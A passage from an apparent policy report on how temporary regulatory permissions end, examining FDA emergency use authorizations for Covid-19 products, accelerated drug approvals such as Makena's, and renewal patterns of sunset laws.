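Unlike Upstart and Payactiv, a company with a new drug generally cannot sell it in the United States until the FDA approves it. If the company loses a temporary permission before approval, it has to stop selling the drug.

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is a temporary permission to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved one in an unapproved way, during a declared emergency. The FDA issued EUAs for Covid-19 vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment. It revoked the hydroxychloroquine EUA after 79 days and later gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval. Other EUAs were still in force in early December 2026, more than three and a half years after the public health emergency expired.

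### How an authorization begins and ends

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code, contains the rules for emergency use authorizations. Before the FDA can issue one, a cabinet secretary has to find that an emergency exists or might well arise. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018) lists the findings that qualify, one of which the Secretary of Homeland Security makes. For Covid-19, the Secretary of Health and Human Services made the finding on 4 February 2020.

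The health secretary must then declare that the emergency justifies authorizing a class of products. The declaration for drugs and biological products, which include vaccines, dates from 27 March 2020. Three separate declarations covered medical devices, which include tests.

Once a declaration is in force, the FDA can authorize an individual product for a serious or life-threatening disease if it passes three tests:

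- It is reasonable to believe, on all the available scientific evidence, that the product "may be effective".
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that a drug works. For an emergency use authorization, the evidence must include controlled clinical trials only "if available", so the FDA can authorize a drug that nobody has yet tested in one. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) quote FDA guidance that describes the emergency standard, "may be effective", as a lower level of evidence than ordinary approval requires.

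The FDA attaches conditions to each EUA. It can limit who may receive the product, and it can require doctors to report what happens to their patients. A device maker that wants to alter its product must check whether the change needs the FDA's agreement or a new EUA, according to the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*.

The FDA can revise or revoke an EUA if the emergency behind the declaration has ended, if the product no longer passes the tests above, or if "other circumstances" make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. The last ground gives the agency considerable discretion. The health secretary can also terminate the declaration, which ends every EUA that depends on it. In either case, patients who have already started an unapproved product may continue with it if their doctor considers that necessary (FDA's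 *FAQs* on the end of emergencies).

A company cannot give itself an emergency use authorization, whereas Google could apply its "experimental" label itself. The FDA must also publish a notice of each authorization and revocation, with its reasons. But the declarations for Covid-19 had no end date, so they continued until a health secretary decided to stop them.

### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

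On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and a related malaria drug, chloroquine, for patients in hospital with Covid-19. BARDA, a federal agency that develops medicines for emergencies, had requested the authorization that same day. When the FDA later revoked it, the agency described the evidence it had originally relied on (FDA, 2020). Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group, and virus levels fell in a French survey of 20 patients. The French comparison group was not randomised, so the treated patients might have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

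The FDA was also responding to a supply problem. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, which made it harder to supply people who took them for approved uses and researchers who needed them for trials. The EUA let the government distribute doses from its national stockpile.

The conditions were sensible as written. Only adults and adolescents who weighed at least 50 kg could receive the drugs, and only if they could not join a clinical trial. Doctors had to report their patients' outcomes through an online form.

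Few doctors reported outcomes. By 22 May the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses of the drug to state and local health authorities. On 26 May, BARDA had outcomes for 1,763 patients, or about one for every 1,360 courses. The true reporting rate was probably higher, because the FDA didn't know how many courses had reached hospitals, and some may still have been in warehouses. But even complete reporting would have been of little use, because there was no comparison group. Of the patients in the reports, 31.7 per cent had died, and nobody could tell whether the drug had raised or lowered that figure.

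On 5 June, investigators in Oxford University's randomised RECOVERY trial announced that they were closing the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial. Among 1,542 patients assigned to the drug, 25.7 per cent had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 per cent of 3,132 patients who received usual care. The ratio of the two death rates over time was 1.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.26. Because that interval includes 1, the trial did not prove that the drug was harmful. But the lower end of the interval corresponds to a reduction in the death rate of only about 2 per cent, which rules out any large benefit. The literature review *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports final figures of 27.0 and 25.0 per cent, which support the same conclusion.

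FDA scientists had meanwhile re-examined the original evidence. The agency's pharmacologists concluded that the recommended doses were unlikely to affect the virus in the lungs and that doses large enough to do so would be too toxic. Other reviewers had found 109 reports of serious heart problems in Covid-19 patients who took either drug, 25 of them fatal. Most of these patients were also taking another medicine that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and only five of the 385 cases in the whole safety review mentioned use under the EUA. The reports were therefore better evidence about prescribing in general than about use under the EUA.

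On 15 June, ten days after the RECOVERY announcement, the FDA revoked the EUA because the drugs no longer met the criteria. Companies could still distribute hydroxychloroquine, since the FDA had approved it for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The stockpile's chloroquine had no approved use, so it could no longer legally be shipped between states.

This is about as quickly as an exemption can end, and two features of the case helped. A trial outside the programme was large enough to produce a clear negative result, which the programme's own reports could not have done. The EUA's holder, BARDA, was a government agency with no sales to protect, and it asked for the revocation. A company that earned most of its revenue from the drug might have disputed the preliminary results and asked the FDA to wait for the full ones.

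### Antibody tests that makers sold before review

An antibody test checks a person's blood for signs of a past infection. In March 2020 the FDA let makers sell Covid-19 antibody tests without any authorization.

Under a policy of 16 March, the FDA would not object if a maker started selling a test after checking its accuracy itself and notifying the agency. The maker could keep selling the test for "a reasonable period of time" while it prepared a request for an EUA. The policy resembled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's no-action letters, except that it covered a whole industry and the FDA examined nothing first.

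The FDA officials Shah and Shuren explained in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* why this had seemed acceptable. Antibody tests were not meant to diagnose current infections, so a wrong result looked less dangerous than one from a diagnostic test. Early use could also help show how far the virus had spread. The FDA had intended the tests only for laboratories with certified expertise, and some of these laboratories checked the products before using them.

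On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged officials to deploy antibody tests quickly and wrote of people "cowering at home" because they had no way to prove their immunity. Nine days later, a House subcommittee complained that the FDA was letting companies sell tests without review. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021), in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, recount both episodes and describe the market that developed in between. Some sellers were established diagnostics companies, while others had previously sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". One company, Bodysphere, falsely announced that it had an EUA.

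Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests that it mistakenly believed would detect active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97 per cent, meaning that 97 of every 100 people who had never had the virus would correctly test negative. The real figure was close to 20 per cent, so about 80 of every 100 such people would have wrongly tested positive.

The FDA also listed the tests on its website, which made them look official. As with Payactiv's "approval", buyers mistook a regulator's acknowledgement for an endorsement, but here the regulator had not reviewed the product.

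Fraud and poor quality were also problems outside the United States. Spain bought hundreds of thousands of faulty tests, and British scientists found that millions of their government's tests were unusable. A stricter FDA could have kept many bad tests out of American hospitals, but it would not have kept them all out of hospitals worldwide.

On 4 May, seven weeks after the policy began, the FDA reversed it. Commercial makers now had to submit an EUA request with their accuracy data within ten business days of notifying the agency. Those already selling had until 18 May. The FDA planned to publish the names of companies that failed to apply. It also recommended minimum standards, including 95 per cent specificity and 90 per cent sensitivity (the share of previously infected people who test positive).

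Even a test that meets those standards can give misleading results. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus. The test will correctly identify 45 of them, but about 48 of the other 950 will also test positive. More than half of the people who think they may be immune because they tested positive will never have had the virus. Shah and Shuren gave the same warning in general terms and suggested that some people might need two tests.

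The numbers below show the problems the FDA had to fix. The count of tests on the market by late April comes from MD+DI, a trade publication, and the enforcement figures come from MedTech Dive. Both outlets were reporting on an article by two FDA officials, Shuren and Stenzel.

| | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the market | 37 | End of March 2020 |
| Tests on the market | About 164 | End of April 2020 |
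| Tests with an individual EUA | 12 | 4 May 2020 |
| Tests removed from the FDA's website | 225 | February 2021 |
| Warning letters to companies | 15 | February 2021 |
| Companies whose tests the FDA could stop at the border | 88 | February 2021 |
| Tests barred from distribution | 240 | Spring 2021 |
| Antibody and similar tests with an EUA | 75 | 13 April 2021 |

By spring 2021, the FDA had barred more than three times as many tests as it had authorized. It had not recalled the barred tests that companies had already sold, so clinics could keep using bad tests they had in stock. Independent checks by the National Cancer Institute did lead to changes. A Chembio test lost its authorization in June 2020 after performing poorly.

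Shuren and Stenzel later called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, in hindsight, they would have required review before sale. West and colleagues agree, and recommend that in the next emergency the FDA set accuracy thresholds and arrange independent testing from the start, rather than after many tests are already on sale. The ten-day deadline was a large improvement on a "reasonable period", because a maker could comply with the earlier policy indefinitely by claiming it was still preparing its request.

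That August, the Department of Health and Human Services restored the relief in another form by deciding that the FDA could not require EUAs for tests that advanced laboratories develop for their own use. West and colleagues expected this to add little to the supply of tests, because the shortages had been in commercial tests, and to reduce the FDA's oversight of small laboratories.

### Pfizer's vaccine, from emergency use to approval

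The FDA issued its EUA for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, at first for people aged 16 and over. In August 2021 it approved the vaccine for the same ages under the brand name Comirnaty. This was a conversion for only part of the population, and the FDA kept reissuing the EUA for groups the approval did not cover and for new versions of the vaccine. By August 2024 the EUA applied only to children from 6 months to 11 years.

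On 27 August 2025, the FDA revoked the EUAs for the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. In *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025), the agency relied on the broad ground of "other circumstances", explaining that approved vaccines now existed for some of the people the EUAs covered and that Covid-19 had become much less deadly as people gained immunity. It stated that safety concerns were not the reason.

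The FDA gave Pfizer notice on 11 July, and Pfizer objected on 28 July. The FDA recorded three objections in a memo on the revocation and answered each of them:

- Pfizer warned that doctors would lack guidance for children partway through a course of its vaccine, and that parents might suspect a hidden safety problem. The FDA replied that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already published advice on switching brands and could update it.
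- Pfizer argued that a single supplier would make shortages more likely. The FDA accepted that only Moderna's vaccine would have approval for children under 5, but saw no evidence that Moderna could not meet demand.
- Pfizer wanted parents to keep the choice of a vaccine with a lower dose of mRNA, the active ingredient. The FDA answered that Pfizer had no data showing that the lower dose was better, or even as good.

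These are reasonable answers for a child at high risk, who could have Moderna's vaccine instead, but they don't help a healthy child. The FDA had approved Moderna's vaccine for people under 65 only if they had at least one condition that put them at risk of severe disease. Pfizer's approval had the same limit and started at age 5, and Novavax's started at 12, according to RAPS (2025), a professional body for regulatory specialists. A healthy eight-year-old could get Pfizer's vaccine under the EUA on 26 August, but two days later no approval covered that child. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the vaccines would stay available to anyone who chose them after consulting a doctor. For a healthy child, that in practice meant finding a doctor willing to prescribe outside the approved use.

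The exemption was converted into full approval for some children and expired for others. In its memo, the FDA described the approved vaccines as available to "certain individuals" in the age group, but it did not separately consider everyone else's situation. It may well have been right that healthy children no longer needed an emergency vaccine.

### What is still in force in December 2026

Emergency use authorizations (EUAs) did not end when the public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023, although many people had assumed they would. That emergency was declared under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act and mainly affected other programmes. EUA declarations are made under a different law and do not depend on it. The day after the emergency expired, the FDA confirmed on its page *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations for Medical Devices* that existing EUAs remained in effect and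 that it could issue new ones. In March 2024 it issued one for Pemgarda, an antibody treatment that helps protect people with weakened immune systems.

On 29 June 2026, Kennedy acted to end the declarations. The three for devices will end on 26 December 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026). The one for drugs and biological products will end on 29 June 2027, according to the same organisation's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). All four were therefore still in force in early December 2026. According to Respiratory Therapy, the department said that reliance on emergency products had declined and that hospitals and manufacturers should move to products with ordinary approval. Much the same was probably true a year or two earlier, but nothing in the declarations required a secretary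 to consider ending them by a particular date.

Six Covid-19 drugs still had EUAs in September 2026, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*.

| Drug | First EUA | Who may receive it under the EUA | Approval for Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | 19 Nov 2020 | Children aged 2 to 17 in hospital who need oxygen or breathing support | Adults in hospital, 10 May 2022 |
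| Paxlovid | 22 Dec 2021 | Adolescents aged 12 to 17 at high risk | Adults at high risk, 25 May 2023 |
| Lagevrio | 23 Dec 2021 | High-risk adults with no suitable alternative | None listed |
| Kineret | 8 Nov 2022 | Adults in hospital with pneumonia and at risk of respiratory failure | None listed |
| Gohibic | 4 Apr 2023 | Adults who have recently gone on a ventilator or similar support | None listed |
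| Pemgarda | 22 Mar 2024 | People aged 12 and over with weakened immune systems, for prevention | None listed |

Baricitinib and Paxlovid were each approved for adults about a year and a half after their first EUA, and both have remained under an EUA for younger patients since then. Lagevrio has been used for almost five years under an EUA alone.

The oldest entry on the FDA's list is an injector for nerve agent and insecticide poisoning, which the FDA authorized in April 2017 under a declaration unrelated to Covid-19. A chemical attack could happen in any year, so there may never be an obvious time to end that declaration.

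### How many products converted?

The FDA's lists show which EUAs are current. They don't give a running total of those that ended in approval or revocation, so the counts below are incomplete, especially for devices.

| | Converted to approval | Revoked | Still under an EUA in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Two of the six on the current list, for adults only; total not found | Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, in a single EUA; total not found | Six |
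| Vaccines | Three (Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax), for some groups | Four, including those three | None of the four |
| Devices, including tests | Total not found | Total not found | Total not found; the rest end on 26 December 2026 |

The fourth vaccine was Johnson & Johnson's. It never won approval, and the FDA revoked its EUA in 2023 at the company's request.

The current list leaves out every drug that lost its EUA and any that moved completely to approval, so the first row does not show that a third of emergency drugs convert to approval. A product can also belong in two columns at once, as Paxlovid does.

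Devices are even harder to count. The FDA sometimes issues an "umbrella" EUA for a whole type of device, and makers can then add products that meet its terms. The FDA keeps no list of the products under some of these umbrella EUAs, so even a complete list of EUAs would not show how many devices people were using. Another umbrella EUA, issued for antibody tests in April 2020, ended that July with no tests authorized under it.

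### The transition plan for devices

In March 2023, the FDA finalised two guidance documents on how device makers should return to the ordinary rules. One covers products sold under pandemic policies in which the FDA said it would not object to their sale. Those policies are no longer in effect. The other covers products with EUAs, and it matters most in December 2026.

Under that second document, a company does not have to stop selling when a declaration ends if the FDA has already accepted its application for ordinary clearance or approval for review. The FDA does not intend to object to continued sales until it makes a final decision on the application.

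Suppose three companies sell Covid-19 tests under EUAs. The first applied in September 2026, and the FDA accepted the application in October. It can keep selling its test in January 2027 and has to stop only if the FDA turns it down. The second applied on 20 December, before the deadline, but it is not covered because the FDA had not accepted its application by the 26th. The third never applied, so its EUA ends and it has to stop distributing its test.

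Companies had 180 days' notice of the December date and had known since 2023 what they would have to do. The FDA had also encouraged them to apply for ordinary approval soon after receiving an EUA. Few of the exemptions described earlier gave their holders so much warning. Under the EU's rules on real-world tests, by contrast, a hiring company that finishes its paperwork late has to switch off its software.

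The plan is legally similar to the failed policy on antibody tests, since in both cases the FDA promised not to object to sales of an unapproved product. But in March 2020 a maker only had to notify the FDA and be preparing a request. Under the new plan, a company must first have submitted an application complete enough for the FDA to accept, which gives the agency data to examine and leads to a decision.

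That decision has no fixed date, so a slow review would prolong the exemption. The FDA has committed to general targets for reviewing device applications, which should limit the delay. A company can't extend the period just by asking for more time.

The government gave twelve months' notice for drugs. The FDA's drug page mentions no allowance for pending applications, so a company such as the maker of Lagevrio may need its application decided, not just submitted, by 29 June 2027.

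### Did early access weaken the trials?

An EUA could discourage research. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. A company that already sells its product under an EUA may also have little to gain from another trial, since good results would bring it few new customers and bad results could drive away existing ones.

*Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, a combined analysis of randomised trials of both drugs, found that many hydroxychloroquine trials had recruitment problems or stopped early. It identified 63 trials that might qualify and obtained usable results from 28. The 14 unpublished trials among them averaged only 93 patients each. Two large international trials, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's SOLIDARITY, supplied almost two-thirds of all the patients.

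The researchers do not blame the EUA, and there are other explanations. Dozens of small trials were competing for the same patients, and discouraging results from large trials would have put people off. The EUA's terms also gave trials priority, at least formally. In the United States, the placebo-controlled ORCHID trial enrolled more than 400 of its planned 510 patients by mid-June 2020, almost entirely while the EUA was in force. RECOVERY recruited over 11,000 patients for all its treatments in about the same period, which suggests that a country's ability to organise one big trial mattered more than whether patients could get the drug outside a trial.

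The vaccines provide clearer evidence. After receiving their EUAs, Pfizer and Moderna offered their vaccines to trial participants who had been given a placebo. Refusing them would have been hard to justify, but the companies lost the comparison group that would have shown how well protection lasted and whether rare harms appeared later.

Defenders of EUAs reply that people also die while waiting for approval. If the FDA had insisted on full approval for Pfizer's vaccine, Americans would have received it about eight months later, after the deadly winter of 2020–21. The number of people saved is hard to estimate because it depends on how quickly the FDA could have completed an ordinary review without the EUA option. But the vaccine worked, and Covid-19 was killing thousands of people a day that winter, so the benefit of having it months earlier must have been very large.

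That argument works less well for hydroxychloroquine, which had no benefit to deliver early, or for inaccurate antibody tests, which may have led people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. By the time the FDA issued Pfizer's EUA, a large randomised trial had shown that the vaccine prevented illness, though researchers were still following the participants. The evidence for hydroxychloroquine was a French survey of 20 patients and a brief report from China. Section 564 allowed the FDA to authorize both under the same standard, "may be effective". It does not itself require a company to finish a trial afterwards, whereas the conditions on accelerated approval are supposed to.

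## Drugs approved early on condition of further trials

In the United States, accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before trials have shown that it helps patients, on condition that the company then runs a trial to find out. Unlike the emergency authorizations for Covid-19 products, it does not require an emergency. The FDA has used it since 1992, so it has the longest record of companies meeting or missing a duty to convert provisional approval to full approval, and of a regulator enforcing that duty.

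### A surrogate first, a trial later

For ordinary approval, a company normally has to show that its drug improves how patients feel, function or survive, which can take years. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can instead rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, if it is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It can also rely on an early clinical result, called an intermediate endpoint. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA can convert the approval to an ordinary one. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval, but it doesn't have to.

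A surrogate can mislead because it measures only part of what a drug does. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), later trials found that patients did not live longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment itself.

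The FDA's accelerated approval route began as a response to the HIV epidemic, but companies now use it mostly for cancer drugs. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* counts 278 accelerated approvals, of which half (139) had converted to full approval.

### Makena's failed trial

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 because, in a first trial, fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. That trial had not shown fewer deaths or illnesses among the babies, and was not designed to. The FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, and required a larger trial to check.

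The larger trial had already begun in November 2009, but its last patient visit was in October 2018, according to RAPS's *Makena withdrawal*. While the trial was running, the drug's owner, AMAG, earned more than $1 billion from Makena.

AMAG announced the result on 8 March 2019. Among about 1,700 women, 11.0 per cent of those who took Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who took a placebo, according to Wayne State University's *Chair highlights press release of AMAG PHARMACEUTICALS Announcement of TOP-LINE Results* (2019). Death or serious illness affected 5.4 per cent of the babies in the Makena group and 5.2 per cent in the placebo group, and chance could easily explain both this difference and the one in early births.

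The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023 (FDA (2023)). Makena had stayed on sale for four years and one month after the failed result, a third of its time on the market.

### What took four years

Most of the dates below come from *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023) by Witten, the FDA official who ran the hearing on Makena.

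| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AMAG announces the failed result | 8 Mar 2019 | – |
| FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 5 Oct 2020 | 19 months |
| Company submits its evidence | 4 Dec 2020 | 2 months |
| FDA grants a hearing | 18 Aug 2021 | 8½ months |
| Hearing begins | 17 Oct 2022 | 14 months |
| Witten reports | 19 Jan 2023 | 3 months |
| Withdrawal takes effect | 6 Apr 2023 | 2½ months |

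The FDA took the first 19 months to propose withdrawal, before the company could appeal. The formal procedure took the remaining 30 months.

Little of that time was due to the company missing deadlines. It had 15 days to request a hearing and did so in nine, and an extension to submit its evidence added only a few weeks. Witten lists no comparable deadlines for the FDA to grant a hearing, hold it or reach a decision. The acting commissioner had withdrawn from the case because of earlier involvement, so the chief scientist took over. Witten then spent a year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions for an advisory committee and finding experts to sit on it.

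At the hearing, both sides agreed that the larger trial had not verified Makena's benefit, which is itself a legal ground for withdrawal. Covis, which had bought AMAG, argued that the first trial still counted. The larger trial had recruited most of its patients outside the United States, and Covis thought these women were at lower risk and so had less to gain. FDA staff answered that the larger trial had nearly four times as many patients as the first, and that staff had found no group of women in it who benefited.

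The committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit for babies. It then voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena prevented early births.

Covis's argument deserved an answer, because doctors had no other approved drug to offer these women. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists supported Makena in 2020 partly for that reason, according to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023). But the dispute was about trials that had already finished, so it is hard to see why resolving it took 30 months.

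In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw Makena and asked for time to let patients finish their 21-week courses. The FDA refused the extra time, BioPharma Dive reported, and the withdrawal took effect immediately. A wind-down period makes sense when stopping a treatment could hurt patients, but the FDA had concluded that Makena's benefits did not outweigh its risks.

### The inspector general's count

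Of the 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2021, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials in May 2022, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. Thirty-five of those, or 34 per cent, had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

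The other 69 had no trial past its original date, so the 34 per cent figure does not measure how often companies finish on time. It also leaves out companies that finished late. A count of incomplete trials would miss Makena's problem too, because the drug was still on sale after its trial had ended.

The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

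### How many cancer drugs helped patients live longer or better?

A 2024 study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff in the medical journal *JAMA* examined 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. Of these, 46 had more than five years of follow-up (HealthDay's *AACR*, 2024), and 20 of the 46 (43 per cent) had shown longer survival or better quality of life (OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*).

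Two newer studies cover more approvals. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) looked only at survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) counted 166 approvals but examined benefits mainly in the 102 that had converted to full approval.

| | Approvals examined | Follow-up | Longer survival | Better quality of life |
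|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from a sample of 2013–2023 | More than five years | 20 of 46 on either measure | Included in the 20 |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012–2020 | Until November 2024 | 27 of 90 | Not counted |
| Tibau and colleagues | 102 that converted, from 1992–2022 | Until August 2024 | 34 of 102 | 14 of the 35 trials that reported it |

The other drugs haven't necessarily failed. For 33 of the 90 approvals in the Naci study, nobody yet knew whether patients lived longer. The other 57 included 27 that had shown a survival benefit and 30 that had not. Some trials also let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progressed, which can hide a real benefit.

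Conversion to full approval can be weak proof that a drug helps patients. Of the 51 early approvals in the Naci study that converted, 26 did so on surrogate measures, without evidence of longer survival. A drug can therefore gain full approval on the same kind of evidence that earned it early approval.

The FDA can convert an early approval to a full one even when the confirmatory trial fails. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. Treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 points on placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA converted the approval anyway for patients who could still walk, citing improvements on other measures that families considered meaningful. Several patients later died of liver failure.

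### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. An FDA advisory committee had voted against ordinary approval, and the agency then used the accelerated route. The inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found similar concerns about only two others. One was Makena's active ingredient, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025).

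The reform made three main changes:

- The FDA must set the conditions of the confirmatory trial before it approves the drug. It may also require the trial to be under way by then.
- Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval when the trial fails or the company does not carry it out properly.

Under later FDA guidance, a trial counts as under way if it has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is making progress towards it. Starting the trial early lets the company recruit patients before they can get the drug outside the trial.

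Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose confirmatory trials had started before approval converted to full approval after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. The early start may not explain the whole difference, since companies may begin sooner when a drug looks promising. Even without the new law, 81 of the 102 trials had started before approval. Makena's trial had also started before approval, and it still took nine years.

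The FDA does not have to use its new powers. Lupkin (2023), in *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies*, quoted a critic who called most of them "discretionary rather than mandatory". In September 2025 the FDA approved Forzinity, for a genetic disease called Barth syndrome, before the company began enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial. Fewer than 150 Americans have the disease, and the company planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. These were reasons for flexibility, but by approving the drug first the FDA gave up its best chance to insist on a trial.

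### Have the delays shortened?

Overdue trials seem to be less late than they used to be. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano report that 24 confirmatory studies in the FDA's database were overdue in January 2026, with a median delay of 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late. The longest delay was 59 months, down from nearly twelve years in 2022.

The two counts are not directly comparable, because the inspector general counted drug applications and Dardouri and DiStefano counted individual study requirements. One application can have several requirements, so the second count would normally be higher. It was lower, which suggests a real improvement, but withdrawals may have removed some of the worst cases without any company finishing its trial sooner.

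Studies disagree on whether the time to conversion has fallen. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Liu and colleagues found a rise from 1.6 to 3.6 years in their more recent sample, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Recent averages can look too short because they don't yet include, for example, a drug approved in 2022 that will take six years to convert. Neither study isolates the effect of the reform, and many trials for drugs approved since then are not yet due.

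Withdrawals have become more common. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021, and 25 from then to early 2026, mostly by asking companies to give them up. But the increase began before Congress acted. The inspector general found that half of all withdrawals up to May 2022 had happened since January 2021.

Only three companies have contested a withdrawal. The dispute over Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, is the only one under the new procedure, and it ended seven months after the FDA proposed the withdrawal. Under the old rules, the dispute over Makena took 30 months but the one over Avastin took only 11, so Pepaxto's case is weak evidence that the new procedure is faster. The new procedure also starts with the FDA's proposal, so it would not have shortened the 19 months the agency took to propose withdrawing Makena.

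Some companies still miss their deadlines and keep selling their drugs. Sarepta, which makes Elevidys, won accelerated approval for another Duchenne drug, Exondys 51, in 2016. It did not produce confirmatory results in the time allowed, and the drug was still on the market in April 2026.

The FDA has similar trouble with studies that the reform does not cover. In 2021, it approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases and required a safety study of 300 patients. Four years later, the company had enrolled 21, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026). The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug.

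### Years of earlier treatment

Defenders of accelerated approval argue that without it, patients would have died waiting for new drugs. The route brought early HIV drugs to market, as well as imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Merck estimates that patients got its cancer drug Keytruda about three years sooner than they otherwise would have.

The record outside cancer is also fairly good. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 57 approvals from 1992 to 2018. Three-quarters had converted to full approval, and accelerated approval had brought the drugs to patients about four and a half years earlier. But in one case the FDA took more than eleven years to withdraw a drug that had not been shown to work.

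Naci and colleagues estimated the benefit of early access to cancer drugs for people insured by Medicare, the public programme for Americans aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received drugs during the period of early access and gained 76,164 years of life between 2012 and 2022, an average of about five months each. But three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the total gain, and four appear to have shortened patients' lives.

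No regulator could have known in advance which three drugs would do so much good, so allowing early access means accepting some failures. But long delays add little benefit, because the best drugs tend to convert quickly. In the Tibau study, drugs that lengthened survival converted after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. Among the breast cancer drugs in the Naci study, early access lasted an average of 16 months for those that lengthened survival and 36 months for those that didn't.

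Naci and colleagues also modelled a limit of 17 months on early access, the median length of a confirmatory trial. Medicare's extra spending for each year of life gained fell by about a third, from $263,371 to $178,728.

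## How to write an exemption that ends

A fixed limit, like the 17 months that Naci and colleagues modelled for cancer drugs, is useful only if it holds. Many legislatures have put end dates on laws, and their experience suggests when such dates hold.

### How often are temporary laws renewed?

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the Israeli parliament's temporary laws had expired, contrary to a common assumption among scholars.

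American tax breaks show the opposite pattern. *Expired and Expiring Temporary Tax Provisions (Including “Tax Extenders”)* (Sherlock, 2022) found that Congress usually renews all or nearly all expiring tax breaks together, often without a systematic review. The Tax Policy Center's *What are tax extenders* adds that their large number makes Congress less likely to consider each one on its merits. Congress renewed the research tax credit 16 times from 1981 before making it permanent in 2015. However, an ethanol tax credit lapsed after 2011, by which time government auditors had found that it duplicated another policy, and most Covid-19 tax relief also expired.

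An exemption may be easier to renew simply because it already exists. For *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (2020), Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy of using physical measures to interrogate terrorism suspects. When the researchers described the policy as new, 59.2 per cent approved. When they described it as already in force, 74.8 per cent wanted to extend it, although they had no information on whether it worked. Support rose by about the same amount whether the policy was six months or five years old.

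The participants were members of the public judging an extreme policy, so regulators might treat a chatbot's exemption differently. But the result suggests that a short first term alone will not make renewal less likely. The rule also has to specify what happens if nobody makes a decision.

### Starting and ending the exemption

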